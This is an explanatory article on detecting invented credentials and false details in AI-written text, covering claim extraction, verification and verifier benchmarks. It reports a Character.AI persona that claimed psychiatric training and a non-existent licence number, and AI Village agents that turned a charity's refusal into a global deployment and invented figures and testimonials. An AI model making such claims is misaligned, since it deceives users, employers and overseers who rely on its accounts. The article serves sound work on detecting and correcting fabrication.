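# Checking AI-written text for invented credentials and other false details

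## What invented credentials are and what it means to check them

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue a passage word by word. When someone asks it for a résumé, a biography or a letter of introduction, it usually produces fluent prose in the right form. But some of the details may have no basis, such as a certificate the applicant never earned or a quotation from an expert who does not exist. Researchers call this hallucination or fabrication, usually without meaning that the model intends to deceive. Checking such a text means comparing each detail with evidence that does not depend on the model, such as the applicant's original résumé or a licensing board's register.

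### Three cases

On 1 May 2026 the Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create chatbot characters and talk to ones made by others. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the service for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description began "Doctor of psychiatry". He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, and the character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. It allegedly then claimed to have attended medical school at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered in Britain. When the investigator asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave a licence number, PS306189. The Board alleges that no valid Pennsylvania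 medical licence has that number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026), a company spokesperson declined to discuss the litigation but said the characters are fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying, and pointed to disclaimers in every chat. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the state has little to prove. Pennsylvania's statute forbids presenting oneself as authorised to practise medicine, as well as practising without a licence, so using a title or claiming a licence may be enough to violate it, whether or not anyone received treatment.

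Character Technologies then filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company warned that it would wind down the platform if it received no suitable bid. Two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general, including Pennsylvania's, set out conditions for any buyer. One was the removal of characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or attorneys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) listed an auction for 1 December and the sale hearing for 3 and 4 December. None of these documents mentions a ruling on Pennsylvania's allegations.

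The AI Village is a long-running project in which AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, pursue open-ended goals and share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four agents running on Anthropic's 2025 Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or inventions, though nobody had asked the agents for a false credential. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

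The exchange with one charity, Heifer International, shows how an invented credential can start from a real event. The agents had built a tool that screens people for benefits eligibility. Heifer replied to two of the agents and declined both times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Further emails said that Heifer had found the tool valuable and had tested it, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was "deploying globally". Opus had received one of the refusals itself, and its memory file contained both the refusal and Sonnet's version. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the models' written reasoning. Other models did better or simply did less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sent only seven emails, all of them accurate.

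Invented people also turn up in published news. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months. Josh Richman described them in a June 2026 post for EFF, which Techdirt republished. EFF tried to contact the site but got no answer, and the site then published an article quoting an executive director EFF has never had. Richman blames the spread of AI-generated news, though his post doesn't prove that a model wrote these articles. EFF could identify the fake experts either way because it knows who works there.

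### Why models invent details

A model trained on many biographies of psychiatrists easily learns that they tend to mention a medical school, some years of practice and a licence. A particular doctor's licence number is hard to learn, because it can't be inferred from anything else and may appear in the training text once or never. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues analysed this problem for arbitrary facts such as birthdays in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Under their assumptions, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong right after its first stage of training.

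Later training could in principle teach a model to leave a detail blank when it doesn't know it, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better on average however small the chance. A developer who selects models by their scores on such a test therefore favours models that guess well. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a guess that is right with probability *p* earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.9.

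Writing tasks have no answer key, but something similar seems to happen with them. A résumé that matches every line of the job advertisement looks better than one that admits a gap. *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* (Takano, 2026) reports an experiment in which a judge model scored usefulness separately from accuracy. Drafts written with no rule against invention got the highest average score for usefulness, by a small margin. No model was trained on these scores, but a developer who did train on scores like them would be rewarding invented qualifications.

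The AI Village logs fit this picture of a form with slots to fill. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up engagement figures for a puzzle game the agents were promoting, its only written reasoning was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Pitches contain such figures, and the agent had none. Tekofsky also reports that OpenAI's o3 often wrote plausible placeholders into its notes when it lacked real data, then treated them as real after the system had compressed the notes.

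### Claims, evidence and verdicts

A text is checked one claim at a time. A claim is a statement that can be true or false on its own. "She is a licensed nurse with ten years in intensive care" contains at least two claims, her licence and her experience, and one may be true while the other is false. The source record is the trusted material the text is supposed to be based on, such as the original résumé or a cited report. A verifier is a model or program, separate from the one that wrote the text, that judges whether evidence supports a claim. A human reviewer can do the same job.

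Faithfulness is agreement between a text and its source record, while factuality is agreement between a text and the world. They often coincide, but a statement can have either one without the other. Suppose a nurse's old résumé lists a current Ohio licence, which in fact lapsed last spring, and doesn't mention that she speaks Spanish. Working from the résumé, a model writes, "She holds an Ohio nursing licence and speaks Spanish." The licence claim is faithful but false, and the Spanish claim is true but unsupported by the résumé. A verifier that checks only against the résumé will pass the licence claim, which could get a hospital into serious trouble, and flag the Spanish claim, which would harm nobody. Both results are correct as measures of faithfulness, but catching the lapsed licence requires checking the state's nursing register.

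The result of a check therefore depends on which source record the verifier receives. An AI Village email accurately repeated Sonnet 4.5's message about Heifer, but the claim was false. It would have failed a check against the charity's own reply.

Set against a given body of evidence, a claim can receive one of three verdicts:

- **Supported:** the evidence backs the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence is incompatible with the claim, as when the résumé gives an expiry date that has passed and the new text calls the licence current.
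- **Not found:** the evidence is silent, as the résumé is about Spanish.

A claim is unsupported if the evidence consulted either contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A check that returns only yes or no doesn't show which is the case. Whoever repairs the text needs to know, because a contradicted claim should be corrected, while one the evidence doesn't mention may only require asking the nurse.

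How much a missing record proves depends on how complete the records are. The Board of Medicine issues Pennsylvania's medical licences, so a licence number missing from its records is false. Imperial College London's records, not the board's, could settle whether someone had studied there. A web search that finds no mention of a nurse speaking Spanish is almost no evidence against the claim, because most people's languages aren't recorded online.

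### Five kinds of invented detail

Takano classifies invented résumé details by comparing them with an unusually explicit source record. A claim sheet breaks the original résumé into single claims and labels each by type, for example as a skill, a credential or a figure. An absence list names plausible things the candidate does not have, such as certifications, tools, levels of a language or experience in a neighbouring field. With only an ordinary résumé, a verifier has to mark a certificate it omits as "not found", but can mark it as "contradicted" if an absence list names it.

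The table gives Takano's five categories with an illustrative example of each.

| Kind | What the source record contains | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identity | No name or contact details | A header with a full name and telephone number |
| Credential known to be absent | An absence list that includes a project-management certificate | "Certified project manager" |
| Dropped qualifier | "Basic Python" | "Python" |
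| Altered claim | "Helped to run a team of four" | "Led a team of twelve" |
| New unsupported claim | Nothing about costs | "Cut supplier costs by 15%" |

A dropped qualifier is hard to catch because the model has added nothing, so a reviewer who scans for unfamiliar facts will find none. For example, a consecutive interpreter speaks after the speaker pauses, which is a different skill from interpreting simultaneously. If the draft drops the word "consecutive", readers can't tell that the person has only the first skill. It is less clear when an altered claim becomes a new one. If "answered client emails" in the résumé becomes "managed client relationships" in the draft, one reader will see a generous rewording and another a new responsibility.

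With some stretching, the categories also fit documents other than résumés. EFF's nonexistent experts are invented identities. Heifer's endorsement is an altered claim, since it was originally a refusal. The testimonials from nonexistent teachers that Sonnet 3.7 wrote for the puzzle game are new unsupported claims. So is a reference to a nonexistent journal article or court case, although a catalogue can often show whether it exists.

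### A chatbot's claims about itself

Unlike a line in a résumé, Emilie's alleged statements are about the system that produced them. Checking whether a nurse holds a licence requires a record about the nurse, but anyone who knows that Emilie is a chatbot can tell that it didn't attend medical school. Looking up PS306189 gave the Board useful evidence, but even if the number had belonged to a practising psychiatrist, the character's claim to hold that licence would have been false. Sonnet 4.5's claim in one of the AI Village emails that it had followed a games channel "for years" can likewise be rejected without looking anything up.

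Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, used this fixed fact to test how models account for their expertise. The study gave sixteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a standing instruction to be a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. In two control conditions, the models were given either no role or the role of an AI assistant. Diep then asked each model four questions about its knowledge, starting with how it had acquired it, and counted the answers in which the model acknowledged being an AI. Models did so in 99.8% to 99.9% of answers in the control conditions, but in 36.2% under the professional roles, ranging from 60.1% for the financial adviser to 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. Some answers described medical school and surgical residencies.

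An answer can fail to mention being an AI without containing a false credential, so these figures do not measure how often the models invented one. Diep's prompts also encouraged false claims, since the neurosurgeon prompt assigned 25 years of experience, and the study tried only one wording for each role. In a follow-up experiment, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised acknowledgment from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The models could evidently acknowledge being AIs while keeping the role, and whether they did so depended heavily on a single sentence in the prompt.

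Character Technologies' defence also draws on the role. The law firm Dechert summarises the argument as saying that a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That argument doesn't address whether the licence claim is true. Some legislators would rather avoid the argument altogether. Cooley notes that Delaware now forbids any "nonhuman entity", including AI agents, from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse".

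## How a document is checked claim by claim

Ruth Adler, a fictional job applicant, asks a language model to write a one-line biography from her notes. The notes, which are the source record, read "bookkeeping certificate in progress; helped run payroll for 12 staff, 2019 to 2021". The model calls her a "certified accountant who led payroll for 120 staff from 2019 to 2021 and holds a CPA licence". CPA stands for certified public accountant, a profession that American states license. The dates are right, but almost everything else is wrong or unsupported, so a single verdict on the whole sentence would give Adler little help in correcting it.

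Automatic checkers split a text into claims and judge each one, since a single sentence can mix true and false details. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) gave this method its present form in *FActScore*, which scored biographies from ChatGPT and two other systems against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 separate facts, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

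### Extracting the claims

A checker first has to decide which parts of the text can be checked. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, an extractor that goes through a text sentence by sentence and uses a language model to select, disambiguate and split. During selection, the model discards sentences with no verifiable content and trims the opinion from those that have some. If Adler's biography had called her "a natural leader who led payroll for 120 staff", the model should drop the praise and keep the claim about payroll. Praise and fact are not always so easy to separate, since "award-winning" reads like praise but also asserts that there was an award.

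Next, Claimify identifies sentences with more than one reading. Metropolitansky and Larson's example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which may or may not mean that both companies did both things. If most readers would agree on the meaning from the surrounding text, the model rewrites the sentence to state that meaning explicitly. Otherwise Claimify drops the entire sentence, including any clear parts. This prevents the checker from judging a claim that the writer never made. But in a biography that someone is about to send to an employer, a false licence would go unchecked if it shared a dropped sentence with an ambiguous phrase, so a person needs to read the dropped sentences.

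The splitting step then breaks the remaining text into separate claims. Adler's sentence should yield five: that she is a certified accountant, that she worked on payroll from 2019 to 2021, that she led that work, that the payroll covered 120 staff, and that she holds a CPA licence.

Each claim must also make sense alone, because the verifier may never see the sentence it came from. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) illustrates this with a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity and his Nobel Prize. A simple split produces "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. A test for missing names misses this if it looks at all the claims together, because "Albert Einstein" still appears in the other claim. CREDENCE therefore inspects each claim separately and puts the name back. It lets a language model repair its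 own split only once per sentence, because repairs can create new faults.

Replacing pronouns is sometimes not enough to make a claim clear on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might reject the claim after finding that he opposes the regulation of healthcare. To test for missing context, they propose writing a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gathering evidence for both versions and comparing the verdicts. If the verdicts differ, the shorter version left out context that affects the result.

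An extractor can also correct errors in the text it is supposed to copy. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, a fact-checking system, illustrate splitting with the sentence "Earth is a blue, flat star", but list "Earth is round" among the resulting claims. This is probably a slip in the paper, but a model that did the same would remove the error before verification. The extraction prompt in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this with an instruction to copy claims exactly, even implausible or contradictory ones. It also allows at most ten claims per text. Min and colleagues counted about 35 facts in an average ChatGPT biography, so with splits that fine, a limit of ten would leave most of a biography unchecked.

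### Evidence, verdicts and repairs

Adler's notes are short enough for the verifier to read in full with every claim. With a long record or a large collection, software must choose a few passages, and it matters whether it chooses them separately for each claim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues tested this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), using 399 complex rumours from Twitter, which they split into 1,169 smaller claims. Human annotators labelled each small claim and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model then judged whether the rumours were true.

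Akhter and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, here the average of the share of true rumours accepted and the share of false rumours caught. The model scored 60.7% when it saw each rumour whole with all its evidence. Splitting the rumour and placing the matching sentences beside each piece raised the score to 65.6%, while repeating all the evidence after each piece gave only 61.2%. In both split tests, the model also received the correct verdict on every piece, which no real checker has. When its own verdicts replaced the correct ones, it scored 64.3% with matched evidence but 44.1% with repeated evidence, although these results varied considerably between runs. Splitting a text seems worthwhile mainly when the checker can find good evidence for each piece.

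The table shows the verdict on each of Adler's claims and the repair that follows from it.

| Claim | Verdict | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler is a certified accountant. | Not found | Replace with the unfinished bookkeeping certificate |
| Ruth Adler worked on payroll from 2019 to 2021. | Supported | Keep |
| Ruth Adler led payroll from 2019 to 2021. | Contradicted | Change "led" to "helped run" |
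| The payroll Ruth Adler worked on from 2019 to 2021 covered 120 staff. | Contradicted | Change 120 to 12 |
| Ruth Adler holds a CPA licence. | Not found | Remove, and ask Adler |

Two of these verdicts are debatable. Someone studying for a bookkeeping certificate could already have an accounting qualification, so the notes make the first claim unlikely but don't rule it out. A lenient verifier might accept that someone who "helped run" payroll led it, though few employers would read the phrase that way.

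The corrected biography reads: "Ruth Adler is working towards a bookkeeping certificate. From 2019 to 2021 she helped run payroll for 12 staff." The claim about the licence goes to a human reviewer, who can ask Adler about it and, if she says she has a licence, look it up in the state's register.

Some uses need one verdict on the whole text. Eldifrawi and colleagues call a text false if any of its claims is false, unverifiable if none is false but at least one is unverifiable, and true only if every claim is true. Adler's original biography is false by that rule. The rule suits documents in which a single invention is unacceptable, but the longer an accurate text is, the more likely it is to fail because of a verifier's mistake. If a verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and its errors are independent, an entirely accurate text of 20 claims has a 54% chance of passing.

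### Factual precision

The alternative is to report a proportion. Min and colleagues measured factual precision:

**factual precision = supported claims ÷ all checked claims**

Adler's biography has one supported claim out of five, or 20%. To score a model, Min and colleagues averaged this figure over all the biographies it wrote, excluding cases where it declined to answer. They asked each system for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to split the text into claims and label them. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, InstructGPT (an earlier OpenAI model) 42.5% and the search-based Perplexity 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure, and most job applicants are more obscure than anyone with a Wikipedia page. These systems are several years old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

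Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose estimates of a system's overall score differed from the human estimates by less than two percentage points. That accuracy doesn't necessarily extend to individual claims, because a miss (accepting an unsupported claim) and a false alarm (rejecting a supported one) cancel out in an average. The overall score could be accurate even if the checker wrongly accepted Adler's CPA licence, as long as it also wrongly rejected someone else's.

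Factual precision ignores omissions because it counts only claims that the text contains. "Ruth Adler worked on payroll from 2019 to 2021" scores 100% although it leaves out her certificate and the size of the payroll. Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model could raise its score by writing less. To detect omissions, a checker has to start from the source record and look for its facts in the text. *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts facts from the evidence, asks a language model which of them the text covers, and gives more weight to important ones such as core biographical details. Someone still has to decide which facts belong in the text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) does this in a system for clinical notes, using an audit that discards facts a note wouldn't be expected to record.

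The formula also gives every claim the same weight. A 20-claim biography with one error has a precision of 95%, whether the error is the month Adler started a job or a CPA licence she doesn't hold. The wrong month would probably embarrass her, but she could lose the job over the false licence, which could also put an employer who relied on it at risk. Raising the required precision wouldn't solve this, since a longer text can contain one false licence and still pass. It is safer to treat credentials separately and hold back any document that contains an unsupported one, whatever its precision.

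The score also depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. If it kept "led payroll for 120 staff from 2019 to 2021" as one claim, Adler's biography would have three claims and score zero. If it instead added two trivial claims to the original five, such as "Adler is a person" and "Adler has worked", the score would rise to three out of seven, or 43%. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, since a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California could also yield the claim "California exists". Two scores are therefore comparable only if the same extractor produced the claims.

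### How splitting goes wrong

Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built the checking tool described in *FACTS & EVIDENCE* and traced 30 of its wrong results to their causes. Badly extracted claims caused 8, faulty evidence caused 16, and wrong judgements of sound claims and evidence caused 6. The sample is small and comes from one tool, but it suggests that claim extraction causes a substantial minority of errors. Several later systems are designed to reduce these extraction errors.

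*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to split text into small claims without losing context. One of its examples is a sentence giving France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. Splitting off "France has a population of 64.5 million" removes the year and the exclusion, so a verifier might compare the figure with a total that includes the overseas departments. But if everything stays in one claim, one wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. TriQua stores a core fact with separate qualifiers attached, and the verifier marks which part is wrong. In Adler's case, the core would be "Adler led payroll", with "120 staff" and "2019 to 2021" as qualifiers. The verifier could then reject the core and the staff count while accepting the dates.

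Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that Min's annotators had labelled. With the largest Qwen model they used, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker, which splits text into bare three-part facts, and 9.0 for VeriScore, which keeps the context within each sentence. TriQua's difference rose to 9.2 points when Liu and colleagues counted a core and its qualifiers as a single claim, so separating them helped slightly.

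Liu and colleagues also tested short claims that came with their evidence, and judging each claim whole worked best. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The same Qwen model scored 86.2 when it judged the claims whole and 85.9 with TriQua. The gap was wider with a smaller Qwen model, at 87.6 against 83.5. TriQua rejected more supported claims because one rejected piece was enough to reject the whole claim. The test didn't involve searching for evidence, which is where smaller claims might help most.

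In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) looked for a middle course by training an extractor. They first trained it on a larger model's examples, then rewarded it for well-formed claims and for splits that led a verifier to the right verdict. Before splitting a sentence, the extractor also identifies relations such as cause, time and negation, so that the pieces can preserve them. The table gives averages over six test settings.

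| Extractor | Pieces per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| DyDecomp, trained to decide when to split | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained extractor | 8.1 | 71.4% |

Both extremes did worse than the two extractors that produced about eight pieces. FActScore's prompt generated overlapping and trivial claims, including one that a date is a date. DyDecomp left so many claims joined together that, on long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, the check caught only 8% of the unsupported answers, compared with 50% for the new extractor. But the new extractor led to more false alarms, with the check accepting 61% of the supported answers, compared with 94% for DyDecomp. DyDecomp also used different models and worked on whole answers, so the number of pieces can't account for the entire gap.

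*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence whole unless its structure is complicated. A language model lists the entities in the sentence and links those that jointly state a fact. If the links form one compact network, the verifier checks the whole sentence at once. If the network is long or falls into separate parts, the verifier checks each link separately, using the full sentence as context. When the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a link, the system writes a more specific claim about it and searches again.

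For the main test, Wang and colleagues matched human-labelled claims to 5,020 sentences in 380 model responses. ElementCheck and two rival systems all gave a verdict on 2,468 of these sentences. On those, ElementCheck was no better than VeriScore at separating supported from unsupported sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 73.8% against VeriScore's 74.4%. It did better than VeriScore, at 57.1% against 51.8%, when it also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those with too little evidence.

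The second search had a larger effect. When the link-by-link check was applied to every sentence, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model caught 16% of the unsupported sentences without a second search and 52% with one, but it accepted 89% of the supported sentences instead of 95%. Using the link-by-link check only for complicated sentences cut the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21% and left balanced accuracy about the same. In the full system, the newer GPT-5.1 caught 80% of the unsupported sentences but rejected a third of the supported ones.

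A claim that the extractor never lists receives no verdict. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand and found one factual error and three missing claims. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini, the share of checkable sentences that received a verdict averaged 81% for ElementCheck, 74% for VeriScore and 44% for FastFact. Some verdicts may be missing because a reworded claim was not matched to its original sentence, so the extractors probably omitted fewer claims than these figures suggest. Extractors also occasionally add claims that the original answer never made. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports finding such a claim in three of the 50 sets of extracted claims inspected.

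A text can deceive even when every claim in it is correct. Suppose Adler's employer grew to 120 staff after she left. Every part of "She helped run payroll at a company that now employs 120 people" would be true, but most readers would conclude that she had handled payroll for 120. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a benchmark of such cases, in which a language model rearranges the contents of television and book summaries so that the individual claims stay correct but the overall account becomes false. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It adds that even a split that does so can lose what the original wording implied. After the individual checks, someone should therefore read the whole text against the source record and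 ask what an employer would take it to mean.

### What correction can break

In an automatic system, a language model usually rewrites the claims that the verifier rejected, and the verifier then checks the new version. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) studied how this loop changes a text in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked each claim against passages from the guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the rejected claims, up to three times. The experiment tested four ways of selecting passages, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

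The researchers audited all 606 rejections from the first round, and a doctor confirmed the ones they classed as real errors. Only 284 of the rejected claims, or 47%, contradicted the guidelines. In 235 cases the verifier had made a mistake. The other claims agreed with a different source or with another version of the guideline.

Many claims recurred across runs, so Masimov and colleagues grouped them to see what happened to each. Of 59 false claims, 38 were cleanly corrected. But of 75 correct claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected, the rewriting turned 15 into errors and weakened another 17. The final answers still contained 49 real errors that the verifier rejected, and the rewriting had introduced 17 of them.

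The procedure still did more good than harm. Only 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained one of those remaining errors. That figure excludes errors the verifier had accepted. From a blind review of 100 accepted claims, the researchers estimated that about 3.2% of the claims accepted in the first round were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. An answer may therefore still contain errors when the verifier has no more objections and the loop stops.

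A weakened claim is harder to notice than a false one. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects "helped run payroll for 12 staff". A rewriting model could replace it with "has some administrative experience", which the verifier would accept because it is true, but Adler's biography would lose its most useful line. Factual precision doesn't measure this loss, and deleting every rejected claim would raise the score to 100%.

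A second opinion before each edit would prevent some of this damage. When Masimov and colleagues gave the same claims and passages to GPT-5.4, it did not reject 45% of the claims that correction damaged, but it agreed with 113 of the verifier's 235 mistaken rejections. For important claims, a person should see the old wording, the new wording and the evidence together.

Eldifrawi and colleagues' system produces an explanation that identifies each error, corrects it and links to sources. A model scores the explanation out of seven, with up to two points for finding the errors, two for correcting them and three for the sources. Four points are enough to pass, so an explanation can pass without correcting any errors.

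The reviewer matters most when the source record doesn't mention a claim. Adler may have passed her CPA examination last month and forgotten to update her notes. A system that deletes every claim it can't find in the record would remove her best qualification, and the biography would still score 100%.

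## Benchmark tests of verifier models

Every correction to Ruth Adler's biography depended on the verifier's verdict. If it had accepted "led payroll", the error would have stayed in the text, and anyone who knew the text had been checked would have trusted it more. Researchers measure how often verifiers make this mistake by testing them on claims that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported. In the tests below, the verifier receives the source document with each claim, so it doesn't have to search for evidence.

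Sentences in which every name is real are especially hard to check. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe an AI-drafted message from their own work that gave an attorney credit for winning an appeal, although he had only discussed the case in writing and had no part in it. Nobody checked the message before it went out. A verifier that only looked for the attorney's name near the case name would have accepted the claim.

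### How verifiers work

An entailment classifier learns from labelled pairs of sentences to judge whether one follows from the other. Given "Adler helped run payroll for 12 staff", it should return a high score for "Adler worked on payroll" and a low one for "Adler led payroll". To handle longer texts, SummaC, an early checker, scores pairs of sentences from the document and the summary, then combines the scores. AlignScore compares longer passages. Both can fail when the evidence for a claim is spread across distant parts of the document.

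Early classifiers had few human-labelled examples of invented details to learn from. MiniCheck (2024) used synthetic data instead. A large model wrote claims that a document did or did not support, and a much smaller model was trained to tell them apart. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the seven-billion-parameter version was trained on 21,000 synthetic examples and 14,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

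A general language model can do the same job without special training. It receives the claim, the document and instructions, and returns a verdict, often with an explanation. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared all three designs on four sets of human-labelled summaries, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with its best instructions, MiniCheck 73.5% and AlignScore 65.2%. GPT-4o scored only 73.0% when it had to check a list of extracted claims instead of the whole summary, so the way it was asked affected the score about as much as the choice between GPT-4o and MiniCheck.

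Worked examples in the instructions usually help. Seo and colleagues gave nine to each of 12 general models, and 11 improved. FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, instead shows the judge model other summaries of the same article, annotated with the errors that people found in them. On 75 articles on which earlier detectors had often disagreed, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0% with nine annotated summaries of each article, while no method without them exceeded 68.8%. FaithJudge suits a leaderboard, where many models summarise the same article, but it wouldn't help check a biography of Adler because nobody has a set of annotated biographies of her.

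In 2026 several companies released very cheap decision models, which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims. Jev cost about five cents per thousand claims and Astra $8.93. Their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.3% and 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14.1%.

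Balanced accuracy can hide even larger differences. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. In one test, the models received 2,675 AI-written responses with their sources and judged whether each response contained anything its source contradicted or didn't support. Three verifiers had nearly the same balanced accuracy.

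| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported responses missed | Supported responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |

An employer checking nursing licences would probably want GPT-6 Sol, because missing an invented licence does far more harm than making a needless phone call. Perplexity Decider would be safer in a system that automatically rewrites whatever the verifier rejects, since false alarms there can damage correct text. Users of a decision model can also choose the minimum probability at which it accepts a claim, and raising it reduces misses but increases false alarms. But Liu, Xue and colleagues found the probabilities overconfident, so a user should set the cut-off using labelled examples rather than assume that claims given a probability of 0.9 are correct nine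 times in ten.

A panel combines several verifiers. The members can vote, or two can judge each claim and a third can decide when they disagree. In a cascade, one verifier decides the claims it is confident about and passes the rest to another. Using Jev and GPT-6 Astra, do Rosario and Atef built a cascade that matched Astra's balanced accuracy at a third of the cost. However, passing on the same share of claims at random did equally well, so Jev's confidence was little help in identifying its mistakes. The cascade also accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, more than Astra alone did.

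### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

Researchers compare many of these verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 earlier datasets. Its test set contains 29,320 claims, each with a document and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The benchmark therefore measures faithfulness to the document, and a false claim counts as supported if the document contains the same error. The claims come from sources such as summaries of news stories and meetings, long answers to questions, and Wikipedia sentences with their citations, but none of the datasets is devoted to résumés.

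The score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets, which range in size from 358 to 16,371 claims. Equal weighting prevents one dataset from dominating the score, but it also means that a few verdicts on a small dataset can move it.

By mid-November 2026, decision models held the top five places on the public leaderboard, led by Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max with 79.45%. Hobbs and Hinson report 79.51% for GauntletScore, which combines three models, with a 95% interval of 78.47% to 80.53%, so the two systems are statistically tied. Progress has been slow; the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck from 2024 scores 77.4%.

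GauntletScore breaks a claim into parts and questions models, called readers, about each part. Readers A and B are inexpensive decision models that check every claim, while Reader C is a slower general model. If A and B both find a claim supported with high confidence, GauntletScore accepts it without running C. This settled 20% of the test claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right. C also checks the remaining claims, and a weighted vote settles disagreements.

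A contradiction counts only when two readers agree on it. Suppose Reader C decides that Adler's notes contradict "led payroll", but A and B find no conflict. C's objection doesn't count as a contradiction, and the other two can outvote it. This protects true claims from one overly strict reader but lets through some false claims that only that reader would have caught. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore caught 77.5% of the unsupported claims and kept 82.5% of the supported ones, while Reader C on its own caught 79.5% and kept 79.7%.

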